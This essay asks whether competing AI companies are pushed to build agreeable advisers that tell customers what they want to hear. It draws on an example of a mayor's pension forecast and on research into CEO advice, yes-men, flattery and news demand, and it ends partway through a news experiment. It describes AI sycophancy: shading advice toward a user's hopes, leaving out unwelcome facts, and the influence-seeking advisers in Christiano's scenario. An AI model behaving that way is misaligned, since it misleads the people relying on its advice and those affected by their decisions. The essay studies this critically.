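# The demand for agreeable advisers, and whether markets select against AI that delivers bad news

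## What an agreeable adviser is and why markets might favour one

People often like advisers who agree with them. Rulers, investors and newspaper readers all show this preference to some degree. It now matters to companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI), because individuals and organisations increasingly ask AI systems what they should do. If customers prefer agreement, a company competing for them may earn more by agreeing with them than by being accurate. The worry is greatest for advice about the distant future, because nobody finds out for years whether the adviser was right.

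Suppose a mayor has made a popular promise to give the city's workers a more generous pension. Her office pays for two AI advisers from rival companies, Alder and Birch, and she asks both whether the city will still be able to afford the promise in thirty years. Alder's answer is yes, provided that the pension fund earns 7 per cent a year. Birch's answer is no, because the fund's record supports an assumption of about 4 per cent. Because returns compound, to pay out 100 million in thirty years the city must set aside about 13 million today if the fund earns 7 per cent, but about 31 million if it earns 4. When the budget has room for only one contract, the mayor renews Alder's.

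The mayor is the *principal*, the one who receives the advice and decides. A principal can also be a firm, a voter or an individual using a chatbot. Alder is an *agreeable adviser*, meaning that the content of its advice leans further towards what the principal believes or hopes than the evidence supports. Birch is a *candid adviser*, one that reports what the evidence supports, whether or not it is welcome. Birch's answer is *unwelcome advice*, meaning advice that contradicts the principal's belief, plan or hope.

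Researchers call the agreeable tendency in AI models *sycophancy*. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes it as overly affirming a user's stated beliefs or preferences, often in ways that make answers less factually accurate. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes uncritical validation of a user's judgements and feelings.

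In *market selection*, suppliers whose products customers prefer grow, while the others shrink or imitate them. One renewal changes little, but if a thousand mayors renew as this one did, Alder's maker expands, and Birch's maker must choose between a smaller business and a more agreeable product. This can happen without anyone at either company deciding to flatter mayors.

### Which agreement counts

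*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) documents how much the meaning of "sycophancy" varies between researchers, and gives the example of two who switched to "agreeableness bias" between drafts of the same paper. Anyone asking whether markets reward sycophancy first needs to separate the several things the word refers to.

Tone is the easiest to set aside, because Birch could say no and Alder could say yes in any tone. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes politeness, warmth, appropriate empathy and genuine agreement from its definition of sycophancy, and reserves the term for agreement in which the model gives up its independent judgement. A market that rewards good manners is harmless, so the concern here is with the content of the advice.

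Agreement in content can also be warranted. If the fund could count on 7 per cent, Alder's yes would be the candid answer and Birch would be too pessimistic. So a single answer rarely shows whether an adviser is agreeable; we also need to know what the evidence supported. Where that is hard to establish, it helps to compare the adviser's answers to different people. Suppose the mayor's opponent, who hopes the promise is ruinous, asks the same question with the same accounts. If Alder tells him no, Alder's answer depends on who is asking.

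An agreeable adviser need not lie. Alder truthfully says that the city can afford the pension if the fund earns 7 per cent, but doesn't tell the mayor that the fund has earned much less. Du and colleagues draw on older research into flattery between people, which often works through exaggeration or by selectively leaving out faults, and so is close to deception but not the same. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* also counts it as sycophancy when a model silently proceeds as if the user's premise were true. A search tool can be agreeable in a similar way by returning documents that fit the slant of the query. Alder would therefore pass a test that only checks an adviser's statements for falsehood.

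Agreeable advice is not always good news. An investor who has spent years predicting a crash wants to read that it is coming, so an agreeable adviser would forecast one. What people believe and what they hope to hear usually match, as they do for the mayor, but they can differ. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. A model that replies that they did nothing wrong contradicts their stated belief but tells them what they wanted to hear. Cheng and colleagues call this *social sycophancy*, which means affirming the person rather than a claim. For long-term advice, bad news is therefore only the most common kind of unwelcome message, since a committed pessimist would also dislike being told that the pension fund is sound.

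The last distinction matters most for the market question. An adviser may shade its report to suit the principal, or the principal may pick an adviser who already agrees. If Alder's model gives the opponent the same answer as the mayor because its makers sincerely favour optimistic assumptions about investment returns, Alder is mistaken but is not shading its report to suit anyone. The mayor still gets the answer she hoped for, because she had two advisers to choose from and kept the one she liked. Training a model not to bend towards its user would remove the shading but would not stop principals from choosing advisers who already agree with them.

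Du and colleagues describe human sycophants as flattering on purpose, to gain something from someone with power over them. AI sycophancy needs no such motive, because it comes from training data, optimisation objectives and design choices. They also point out that people often flatter in front of others, who may see through it and mock it, whereas a conversation with an AI usually has no audience. If Alder's yes had come from an aide at a council meeting, somebody might have asked about the 7 per cent.

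### The hope that AI would cure short-term thinking

This is more than a minor consumer problem because so much depends on AI advice. Leaders neglect long-term costs partly because those costs are hard to see. A capable AI could project a city's pension fund year by year and explain the result in plain words, at a price any town hall could afford. On the hopeful view, ordinary self-interest would then lead to better decisions. A mayor who does not want her city to go bankrupt would ask what will happen, learn that the fund will run out, ask what she could do instead, and change course.

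The hope depends on an AI that is both competent and on her side. The second requirement is usually called *intent alignment*. Paul Christiano, the researcher most associated with the term, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns the system's aims, not its knowledge. An intent-aligned adviser can still misjudge investment returns, just as a loyal assistant can, and forecasting more accurately does not make an adviser better aligned.

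The hope that AI will improve on human judgement matters in a dispute about whether people will gradually lose influence to AI. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, describes states that are funded by taxes on AI profits and so have little reason to represent citizens whose labour they no longer need. It argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. A critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could handle complex challenges better and even increase people's effective control over events.

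That answer may well be right about what aligned AI could do. But it assumes that people will have advisers willing to contradict them and will keep employing them afterwards. The mayor does not want a bankrupt city, but she also does not want to reopen a promise she made in public, and this week she feels the second wish more strongly. An adviser with better forecasts would still have to decide which wish to serve.

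### Whether an AI that flatters on request is misaligned

If the mayor wants to hear yes and Alder says yes, whether Alder has succeeded at alignment depends on what "want" means. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes what a person instructs from what the person intends, and warns that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists six things an AI might align with, and they lead to different answers in the mayor's case.

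| What the AI aligns with | In the mayor's case | Does Alder's yes satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Assess whether the city can afford this" | No |
| Intentions | To learn the answer, or to gain support for a vote | Only if she wants support |
| Revealed preferences | She keeps advisers who agree with her | Yes |
| Informed preferences | What she would choose if she knew the fund's record | Probably not |
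| Interests | A solvent city, but also re-election | Partly |
| Values | Keeping faith with workers and taxpayers | No |

Only the row about behaviour favours Alder. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are an inadequate target, because choices can be misinformed or harmful, or can reflect what people have got used to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, arguing that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about them and should not itself be the target. On either account, Alder has failed. This seems the better reading for most principals. The mayor wanted a yes because she wanted the pension to be affordable, and an unfounded yes does not make it affordable.

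Serving what she would endorse on reflection has its own dangers. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) observe that people are at odds with themselves. They model a person as a set of parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, together with a procedure that turns the parts' wishes into action. If an AI serves the output of that procedure and is asked to make someone more productive, it might do so by weakening the person's interest in friends and family. If it instead serves the parts, as it understands them, and is asked to find a nice holiday for a couple, it might conclude that the user secretly wants to separate and book somewhere dreadful to hasten a quarrel.

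Candour avoids the worst of both approaches. Birch tells the mayor what the fund can bear and leaves the decision to her, without giving in to her wish for comfort or acting on a theory of what she really wants. Like any adviser, Birch still has to choose which facts to put first, but that gives it much less power than booking the holiday would.

The case is harder if the mayor has reflected and still wants a yes. She will leave office in eight years, the costs come due in thirty, and she needs a document to show the council. If Alder says yes, it is well aligned with its principal but fails the workers and future taxpayers, who never hired it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises the question of whether an assistant should answer to its user alone or also weigh other people's well-being. Intent alignment, taken as loyalty to one operator, leaves that question open, and long-term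 public decisions affect many people who have no part in making them.

Companies can observe whether customers renew, but not what those customers would endorse on reflection. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) builds a scenario on this kind of gap. Trial and error is a powerful way to reach goals that can be measured over a short period, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. Persuading someone is such a goal, but helping them work out what is true is not, because success is hard to measure. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing people's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge. In his scenario, the measurable goal diverges from the real one as optimisation improves, and investors are surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing that their money has changed the world.

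Christiano expects people to notice such failures for a while and repair them with better measures, until the system grows too complex for people to repair. He also describes AI systems that seek influence and make sensible-looking policy recommendations so that more people will consult them. *What failure looks like* is a reasoned scenario and offers no data on how fast any of this would happen. The argument about markets does not require AI that seeks influence, because an adviser with no aims of its own will spread just as well as long as customers keep renewing it.

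### The argument in four premises

The case that markets select against AI that delivers bad news can be put as follows.

1. Customers prefer agreement. Between an agreeable adviser and a candid one, principals tend to choose, pay for and return to the agreeable one.
2. Companies can detect this preference and supply what it favours.
3. Competition passes the preference on, so that companies which supply agreement gain customers and their rivals shrink or follow.
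4. Outcomes that arrive late do not correct the result.

Companies that compete to sell AI advice will profit from telling customers what they want to hear about the long term, and candid advisers will lose market share.

The premises and the conclusion are all matters of degree, so a slight preference for agreement would tilt the market only slightly and leave plenty of room for candid advisers. The premises also don't assume a technical failure, since engineers could succeed in building Birch and still lose the contract.

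The first premise can hold for reasons that don't reflect badly on the customer. Some people have a *confirmation motive* and want a source because it agrees with them. Others have an *accuracy motive* and want a source because it is right, but they may still choose the agreeable one through *quality inference*, judging a source more competent because its report matches what they already believed. A mayor who thinks the pension is affordable has some reason to doubt an adviser that says it isn't. The premise fails if principals who have a real choice between equally priced and equally courteous advisers hire and keep the candid ones at least as often as the agreeable ones. Evidence for the premise must show that people favour agreeable advisers when they hire, not only that they enjoy flattering answers.

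For the second premise, the obvious tools are renewals, user ratings and the *A/B test*, in which a company gives some users a new version of a product and the others the old one, then compares their behaviour. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025 suggests that a company can make a model more agreeable without intending to, by keeping whichever version scores better. The premise would be false if agreement did not affect these measures, or if developers could not make a model more agreeable without making it visibly worse at its work.

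Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have few incentives to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. Their claim concerns each company's incentives, but the third premise also requires competition between companies to strengthen the pull towards sycophancy. Evidence that candid advisers keep their customers or can charge higher prices would count against that premise. So would evidence that competition makes advisers more accurate, perhaps because rivals expose one another's errors. If a monopolist flattered its customers just as much, the cause would be the customers' preference for flattery rather than competition.

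The fourth premise concerns *feedback*, meaning independent evidence of whether the adviser was right. The mayor will have retired before the pension fund runs out of money, and Alder's maker may no longer exist. But some evidence about thirty-year advice can arrive sooner. The fund reports its returns every year, and an attentive council could learn a good deal from three years of poor returns against an assumed 7 per cent. The premise fails if customers watch such interim results and drop the advisers whose forecasts look wrong, or if a record of accurate short-range forecasts reliably identifies the advisers worth trusting at long range.

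## How leaders come to be surrounded by agreement

Leaders paid for advice long before AI companies sold it, and their habits are useful evidence on the first premise, that customers prefer agreement. A leader can end up hearing little but agreement in three ways. She may consult people who already think as she does. The people around her may slant what they tell her to suit her. Or she may come to dislike those who bring bad news and stop asking them.

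The ways a leader comes to be surrounded by agreement look similar from outside, but they aren't equally good evidence that the leader wants it. A leader who picks a like-minded adviser or drops an unwelcome one is showing a preference for agreement, while one whose staff slant their reports may have no such preference and might be appalled to learn what the reports leave out.

### Asking people who already agree

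The most direct evidence on whom leaders choose as advisers comes from McDonald and Westphal's *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends* (2003). In January 1999 they sent a questionnaire to the chief executives of 600 large companies and received usable answers from 241. The chief executives reported how often in the past year they had asked top managers at other companies for advice on strategy, named those managers, and said whether each was a friend or an acquaintance. McDonald and Westphal then looked up whether each adviser worked in the same industry as the chief executive and had a similar career background, for example in sales or engineering. They also wrote to the advisers, and 605 replied. Chief executives and advisers gave closely matching accounts of how often they had talked, and agreed 94 per cent of the time on whether they were friends.

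On average the chief executives had asked for advice about nine times in the year. Roughly three-quarters of these conversations were with friends, and about as many were with people in the same industry. McDonald and Westphal judged how well a company was doing by how highly the stock market valued it compared with others in its industry. When a company was doing badly, its chief executive asked friends more often and acquaintances less, and similarly turned more to people in the same industry and less to outsiders. The total amount of advice hardly changed.

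McDonald and Westphal then measured how much each company changed its range of products and countries over the next two years. Companies whose chief executives had relied on friends for advice changed less than those whose chief executives had asked people outside their circle. The difference was larger among companies that had been performing poorly, which were the most likely to need change. Three to four years later, struggling companies whose chief executives had relied on friends had generally done worse. Most of that gap disappeared once McDonald and Westphal allowed for how little those companies had changed.

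The simple correlations are modest. Chief executives who asked friends for advice more often tended to change their company's product range less afterwards, with a correlation of −0.27, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Asking friends accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation between companies in how much the product range changed.

A more serious weakness is that nobody recorded what the friends said. McDonald and Westphal inferred agreement from the type of relationship, relying on earlier findings that friends tend to share professional opinions and feel obliged to support each other. They consider the common belief that a real friend tells you hard truths, but reply that an honest friend who shares your assumptions will agree with you. This seems right, and it means a leader can surround herself with agreement even if nobody flatters her. The mayor who keeps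 Alder because its makers sincerely favour optimistic assumptions is in the same position.

Chief executives may also have called friends for reasons that have little to do with agreement. It is easier to admit to a friend that the strategy may be failing. McDonald and Westphal note that chief executives often avoid asking their own directors, whose job includes judging them. Others in the industry may know more about it, or may only seem to, since people tend to think those who share their views have better judgement. The companies' later decline is evidence against friends having been better informed, though they may well have comforted the chief executives who wanted it.

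The study is observational, so an unmeasured trait could also explain both halves of the result. A stubborn chief executive might ring friends and refuse to change course, without the calls making any difference. McDonald and Westphal partly address this by controlling for each person's earlier advice habits. They found the same shift on five of six measures in a later survey that included 123 of the companies. A lifelong habit of ringing friends is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but stubbornness that appears only under pressure still could be.

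*CEO advice seeking*, a review of 65 studies by Ma, Kor and Seidl, reached a similar conclusion. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *Confirming behaviour* (2020), chief executives of struggling companies prefer advisers inside the firm, who are more likely to confirm what the executives already think. When they do go outside, they choose friendly contacts or people with similar backgrounds. The review also describes these chief executives as particularly prone to seek advice, whereas McDonald and Westphal found no general increase. Both findings can be right if the executives seek the extra advice inside the company, which McDonald and Westphal didn't study.

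The review also contains evidence that the preference for agreement depends on a leader's goals. Chief executives pursuing innovation, or trying to set their company apart from rivals, rely more on outside contacts because they need ideas they don't already have, while those running a stable business for efficiency rely more on insiders. So the same person might want a candid adviser when planning a new product and an agreeable one when defending an old decision, such as a pension promise made in public.

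Some leaders do seek criticism, and their organisations seem to do well. *Two roads to effectiveness*, a study of chief executives and top teams at 65 firms, reports that firms performed better where the chief executive sought feedback, especially where colleagues did not see the chief executive as having a vision. Guidice and Vestal (2019), in *The determinants and performance consequences of CEO strategic advice seeking*, surveyed 287 heads of nonprofit agencies in Florida and found that more advice from outside the organisation was associated with better performance. Neither result shows that these leaders preferred to hear that they were wrong, since outside advice can be agreeable too. But both results make it hard to claim that leaders in general avoid information they might not like.

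In McDonald and Westphal's survey, chief executives sought more advice from friends and less from others when a larger share of the directors had joined the board before the chief executive took over. Such directors owe the chief executive less, so scrutiny seems to make chief executives rely more on friends. But McDonald, Khanna and Westphal (2008), in *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle*, found that some features of corporate governance lead chief executives to consult advisers whose views differ from their own, and that this improves company performance. I can't be sure from these findings which effect is usually larger.

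### Why subordinates shade their reports

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why a leader who wants the truth can still end up with agreement because of how she pays for advice. The mayor from the earlier example corresponds to the manager in the paper's model.

A leader asks her treasurer what the pension fund will earn. He studies the accounts and arrives at 4 per cent. Her own rough impression is 7 per cent. Nobody will know the true figure for decades, so for now she can check his report only against her impression. She wants him to work hard, so she pays a bonus that grows as his report gets closer to what she thinks. This is reasonable, because if both are trying to estimate the same number, a careful report will usually be closer to her impression than a careless one.

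But the treasurer can now earn the bonus either by studying the accounts or by working out what the mayor thinks. Suppose he gathers from her remarks that she has about 7 per cent in mind, though he may have misread her. His most profitable report is his best guess at her impression, which differs from his best guess at the truth.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two are. Let *S* be the error variance of his own analysis, *M* that of her impression, and *H* that of his reading of her. Assume that the errors are independent, that he knows nothing else about future returns, and that the bonus falls with the square of the gap between his report and her impression.

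- An honest treasurer gives her view a weight of *S* / (*S* + *M* + *H*), because her impression contains some information.
- A treasurer who maximises his bonus gives it a weight of (*S* + *M*) / (*S* + *M* + *H*).

If *S* is 1, *M* is 4 and *H* is 1, the honest weight is one-sixth and the profitable weight is five-sixths. The honest treasurer moves from 4 per cent to 4.5 per cent, while the one who wants the bonus reports 6.5 per cent. The evidence justifies half a point of the second treasurer's move, and the other two points make him an agreeable adviser. The unwarranted weight is *M* / (*S* + *M* + *H*), so it grows as the mayor's judgement gets worse.

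She can't easily undo this, even if she knows exactly how he calculates. To recover his original finding, she has to remove the influence of her own impression, but she doesn't know how he misread it, and the correction multiplies his misreading by five. Her reconstruction would typically be wrong by about five percentage points, compared with about one for his original analysis. If he reads her impression perfectly, he repeats her number and his work on the accounts is lost.

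Most people also dislike misleading their employer, so a real treasurer might settle between 4.5 and 6.5, and a larger bonus would move him closer to 6.5. Without a bonus he has no reason to distort the report, but he also has no financial reason to work on it. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the pressure to conform tends to centralise decision-making.

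Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that a firm has to choose between effort and truthful reporting. They show that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, gets the worker to provide both. So incentive pay does not inevitably produce yes-men. They still appear wherever nobody writes such a contract, and a mayor who enjoys hearing the 6.5 figure has little reason to write one.

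The model also implies that a sensible boss would hide her opinion until the report was in. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* objects that bosses with yes-men usually do the opposite and make their views plain. One explanation it offers is that most bosses have their own bosses, who judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them. A manager whose staff all disagree with her looks incompetent, so she makes sure they know what to say. In that case the agreement is mainly for her superiors to see, just as the mayor's report is for her council. An adviser who convinced her in private that she was wrong, and then put it in writing, would be no use to her.

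Not everyone conforms, though. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, model a person who may defy an instruction in order to look talented, since only someone with good information of their own could safely ignore it. Similarly, a reader of the Overcoming Bias post reported that disagreeing with management was the fashion in technical workplaces. People may also disagree for show, so a contrarian adviser isn't necessarily candid.

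### What flattery does to a chief executive

Prendergast's argument is theoretical, but Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set Up for a Fall*, measured how much flattery chief executives receive and what happens to their companies afterwards. They first surveyed American companies in 2001, and their final sample had 451 chief executives. They also surveyed people in a position to flatter these executives, mostly directors and top managers, and 3,135 answered.

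Those people admitted that, on average, they had slightly overpraised the chief executive's strategic insight 3.6 times in the past year and had expressed more agreement than they felt 3.3 times. In a preliminary interview, one manager described congratulating a chief executive on leading his company through a difficult period. Conditions in the industry had been improving and might have explained the recovery, "but I didn't mention that". This is the same kind of omission as Alder's silence about the fund's record.

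Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing how chief executives rated their own judgement and leadership with how their colleagues rated them. Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.24, and the overconfident ones were slower to change strategy when their companies did badly. The direct correlation between flattery and later strategic change was −0.29, about the same size as McDonald and Westphal's result for friends. The two studies are not fully independent, since Westphal worked on both and both rely on surveys that 42 per cent of chief executives answered.

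The flattered chief executives still received bad news. Park et al. counted how often colleagues told them negative information about performance, competitors and the progress of the strategy, and found no significant relation with flattery. Park et al. argue that these chief executives blamed the industry or their managers for the problems instead of their own strategy. This matters for judging AI advisers, because a system could report every unwelcome figure accurately and still leave its user believing that the plan was sound.

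The study also found that most of the effect came from directors and managers at other companies, not from the nervous subordinates usually pictured as yes-men. Subordinates were only a small share of the potential flatterers. The flatterers' motive was probably advancement, since earlier research by Westphal and Stern had found that people who flatter a chief executive are more likely to be recommended for a seat on another company's board. High-status chief executives attracted the most flattery, but they were no more likely than others to seek out lower-status people. They seem to have received the flattery without looking for it, so this is weaker evidence of a preference for flattery than McDonald and Westphal's findings.

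Park and colleagues estimate that, at poorly performing companies, a chief executive who received one standard deviation more flattery than average was 64 per cent more likely to be dismissed. That is a relative increase, so a 5 per cent chance of dismissal would become about 8 per cent.

In *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Block (2001) objects that companies which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the market corrects the problem, while governments have no such feedback. The dismissals suggest that he is partly right. But the process was slow. Park and colleagues measured flattery in 2000, strategic change up to 2003, and dismissals as late as 2007. The people dismissed were also those who took the advice. The flatterers mostly worked elsewhere, and nothing in the results suggests that they suffered for it.

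### Disliking the person who brings bad news

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when their careers don't depend on it. Rosen and Tesser named this the "MUM effect" in 1970. In their experiment, participants learned that another student needed to phone home for either good or bad news. When they passed on the message, they were more willing to mention that the news was good than that it was bad.

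People have some reason to be wary of delivering bad news. In *Shooting the Messenger*, John, Blunden and Liu (2019) ran eleven experiments and found that people dislike those who bring bad news, even when the messenger is plainly innocent. In one experiment, the news was the result of a random draw for small stakes. Big Think's *"Shooting the messenger" is a real condition, explain scientists* describes a chance to win an extra $2, which depended on a number that a research assistant picked.

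John and colleagues think that the dislike of messengers comes partly from a need to make sense of what has happened. It was stronger when the bad news was unexpected, and it was associated with a mistaken belief that the messenger had meant harm. Participants disliked the messenger less when they learned that the messenger wished them well. An adviser who warns a confident leader therefore risks being disliked, because the leader doesn't expect the warning and may suspect a motive. An adviser whom the leader already trusts could probably give the same warning and be disliked less for it.

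These experiments measured liking, and a leader can keep an adviser they dislike. They also involved strangers, trivial sums and news about something already settled. A warning about a pension fund, however, gives the mayor time to act, and she might be grateful for it. The experiments make it plausible, but don't show, that candid advisers lose their positions more often.

A ruler who gets rid of able advisers may be guarding against betrayal rather than avoiding bad news. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, model a dictator who must choose a chief minister, knowing that an enemy may later try to recruit the minister for a coup. A competent minister can tell which plots are likely to succeed and join only those. A less competent one can't tell, and since the punishment for a failed plot is severe, he is safer staying loyal. A dictator, especially a weak one, may therefore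 choose a mediocre minister.

Loyalty in this model means not joining a plot, which is separate from agreeing with the dictator. The mediocre minister might contradict the dictator every day, and the dictator might wish the minister were cleverer. The court could still look like a collection of yes-men to an outsider, because the ablest people are missing and the advice is bad. A dictator who trusted an AI system not to join a plot would lose this reason for preferring a mediocre adviser and could choose the most capable system available, but if he also disliked contradiction, he would still want it to agree with him.

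### When executives consult an AI

AI also removes some of the human obstacles to candour. It has no career to protect or board seat to seek, although its maker wants customers to renew their contracts. A chief executive who would be embarrassed to admit doubts to a director or an acquaintance could admit them to a chatbot in private. If struggling chief executives turn to their friends out of embarrassment, AI might widen the range of advice they hear.

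Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) tested what managers do with such advice in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*. They showed more than 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to forecast it a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to their peers, after which everyone could revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than the peer group's.

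The study covered one share over one month and used a model that much newer ones have overtaken, so it is weak evidence of how accurate AI advice is now. It also doesn't establish that ChatGPT was agreeing with users. A model that makes everyone more optimistic may be repeating a rising trend, whatever the user believed beforehand. To detect agreement, the researchers would have had to check whether it reinforced the views of users who were already pessimistic.

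In McDonald and Westphal's survey, companies whose chief executives took advice from fellow executives tended to stay on a failing course, but in the ChatGPT experiment, talking with fellow executives made people more cautious. One likely reason is that the chief executives had picked their own advisers, while the participants talked to whoever was in the room. The researchers also decided who would use ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether an executive would choose an agreeable model over a candid one, or go back to it after losing money on its forecast.

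## Why news audiences prefer sources that agree with them

News audiences offer better evidence than chief executives' phone calls on why people favour agreeable sources, because people choose their own news and researchers can read what they chose. A conservative may watch a conservative channel because he enjoys hearing that he is right (a confirmation motive) or because he thinks the channel is more accurate (a quality inference). Either reason would lead him to the same channel, so viewing figures alone can't show which one matters.

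### How strong the preference is

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, participants stated an opinion or made a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract. They then chose what to read from a list of titles, half of which supported their view. On average, participants preferred the supporting articles by 0.36 standard deviations, which means they chose them about two times in three.

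The preference was strongest on religion and values (0.48) and politics (0.46), and weakest on business and organisational questions (0.20). In studies that compared levels of commitment, it was stronger among people strongly committed to their view (0.43) than among those with little commitment (0.15). Hart and colleagues counted people as strongly committed if, for example, they had to justify their view to an audience. A pension forecast is a business question, but the mayor has promised the pension in public, so she may behave more like a partisan than a manager.

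The preference reversed, to −0.39, when opposing information was more useful for the task at hand, such as preparing for a debate, although this was true of only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis. As everyday examples, Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people have a house inspected even when they love it, and that they may ask for a second opinion before major surgery even if they like the surgeon.

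High stakes alone did not have this effect. The preference for agreement was about as strong on issues with consequences for the participant (0.39) as on issues without them (0.35). So a person with a lot to lose may not look for bad news unless she can see a use for it. The mayor might consult Birch the night before she faces a hostile council, and Alder when she is writing a speech to defend her promise.

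Two of the results suggest that people were partly protecting their beliefs. First, the preference for agreement was 0.41 when the articles came from experts and disappeared when they came from novices. Someone who wanted the truth should be especially interested in what an opposing expert has to say. Second, confident people showed less preference for agreement (0.23) than unconfident people (0.45). If people avoided opposing articles because they expected them to be wrong, the most confident should have avoided them most. But this second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some studies measured confidence through mood or anxiety.

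The studies in the analysis are also mostly old, with a median date of 1981. Most participants were students choosing what to read in a laboratory, and they paid nothing and had no adviser to hire or dismiss.

### How trust can follow agreement

A person who doesn't care whether a source agrees with her can still come to trust agreeable sources more. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) bases a theory of slanted news on this point. Suppose the mayor wants only to learn the truth and is 80 per cent sure that the pension is affordable. She consults an unfamiliar source, which she thinks is equally likely to be always right or right only 60 per cent of the time.

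Before she hears the report, she can work out how likely each kind of source is to say R.

- An excellent source reports R whenever R is true, so she expects R from it with probability 0.80.
- A mediocre source reports R when R is true and it gets the answer right, or when L is true and it gets the answer wrong. The probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

If the report is R, the probability that the source is excellent becomes 0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.56), or about 59 per cent. If the report is L, it becomes 0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.44), or about 31 per cent. The mayor trusts the source more when it agrees with her because a source that makes mistakes is more likely than an excellent one to contradict something that is probably true.

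The L report also lowers her confidence that the pension is affordable, from 80 per cent to 50, so she isn't being closed-minded. She changes her mind about the pension and the source at the same time, as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, requires.

Her view of the source changes again if she learns the truth.

| Source's report | Trust before the truth is known | Trust if R proves true | Trust if L proves true |
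|---|---|---|---|
| R | 59% | 62.5% | 0% |
| L | 31% | 0% | 62.5% |

Suppose a source reports R, the answer the reader did not want. If L turns out to be true, she knows that the source is mediocre, because an excellent source never makes a mistake. If R turns out to be true, the probability she gives to the source being excellent doubles, from 31 to 62.5 per cent. Once she knows the truth, the answer she had expected no longer affects how she rates the source.

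People tend to put more trust in news sources that share their politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 2002 survey in which nearly 30 per cent of American conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News said, against less than 15 per cent of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were less than 20 per cent of conservatives and more than 35 per cent of liberals. Viewers who applied Bayes' rule to different starting beliefs could give the same answers, although people often take such results as evidence of a taste for confirmation. Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, similarly argue that surprise, as well as partisan motive, affects how people respond to the same political information from different media.

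### An experiment that separates the motives

To separate the motives, researchers need to change what people believe about a source's slant and then see whether they still want it. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) did this in *The Demand for News* with over 7,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020. About 5,000 took part in the two main experiments, and the rest in follow-up studies.

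The first experiment concerned a bill to raise the minimum wage to $15. Respondents read the two main findings of the Congressional Budget Office, the non-partisan body that estimates the effects of legislation for Congress. The bill would lift 900,000 people out of poverty, which helped the Democrats' case, and would reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs, which helped the Republicans'. Half the respondents, chosen at random, then learned that the *Boston Herald* had reported the job losses but not the fall in poverty. The other half learned that it had reported both. Both statements were true, because the newspaper had published one article of each kind.

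The second experiment reversed the direction of the slant. It concerned a Republican healthcare plan that would cut the deficit by over $100 billion and leave over 20 million more people uninsured. Half the respondents learned that the *Herald* had reported only the rise in the uninsured, and the other half learned that it had reported both figures. Chopra and colleagues did not describe the newspaper as biased in either experiment. They chose the *Herald* partly because few people had firm views about it. Only 3 per cent of respondents had read it in the previous year.

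Every respondent could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter containing the *Herald*'s top three articles on economic policy. Chopra and colleagues sent it for a month to those who signed up, so people who didn't want the messages had a small reason to decline. Afterwards, respondents rated how accurate and how politically slanted they expected the newsletter to be.

If readers cared only about accuracy, omitting an important fact should make the newsletter less attractive to them, whichever side the omission helped. If they cared only about confirmation, an omission that helped their own side should make it more attractive. If they cared about both, an omission that hurt their side should clearly reduce sign-ups, while one that helped their side would make the newsletter more appealing as confirmation but less appealing as a source of accurate news.

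| Voters | Fact the newspaper left out | Change in perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Sign-ups when it reported both facts | Change in sign-ups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | One that helped Democrats | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 |
| Biden | One that helped Republicans | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6, not significant |
| Trump | One that helped Republicans | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 |
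| Trump | One that helped Democrats | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5, not significant |

The newsletter lost nearly half its Biden-voting subscribers and about a quarter of its Trump-voting ones when it was slanted against their side. Slant in their favour made no clear difference to either group.

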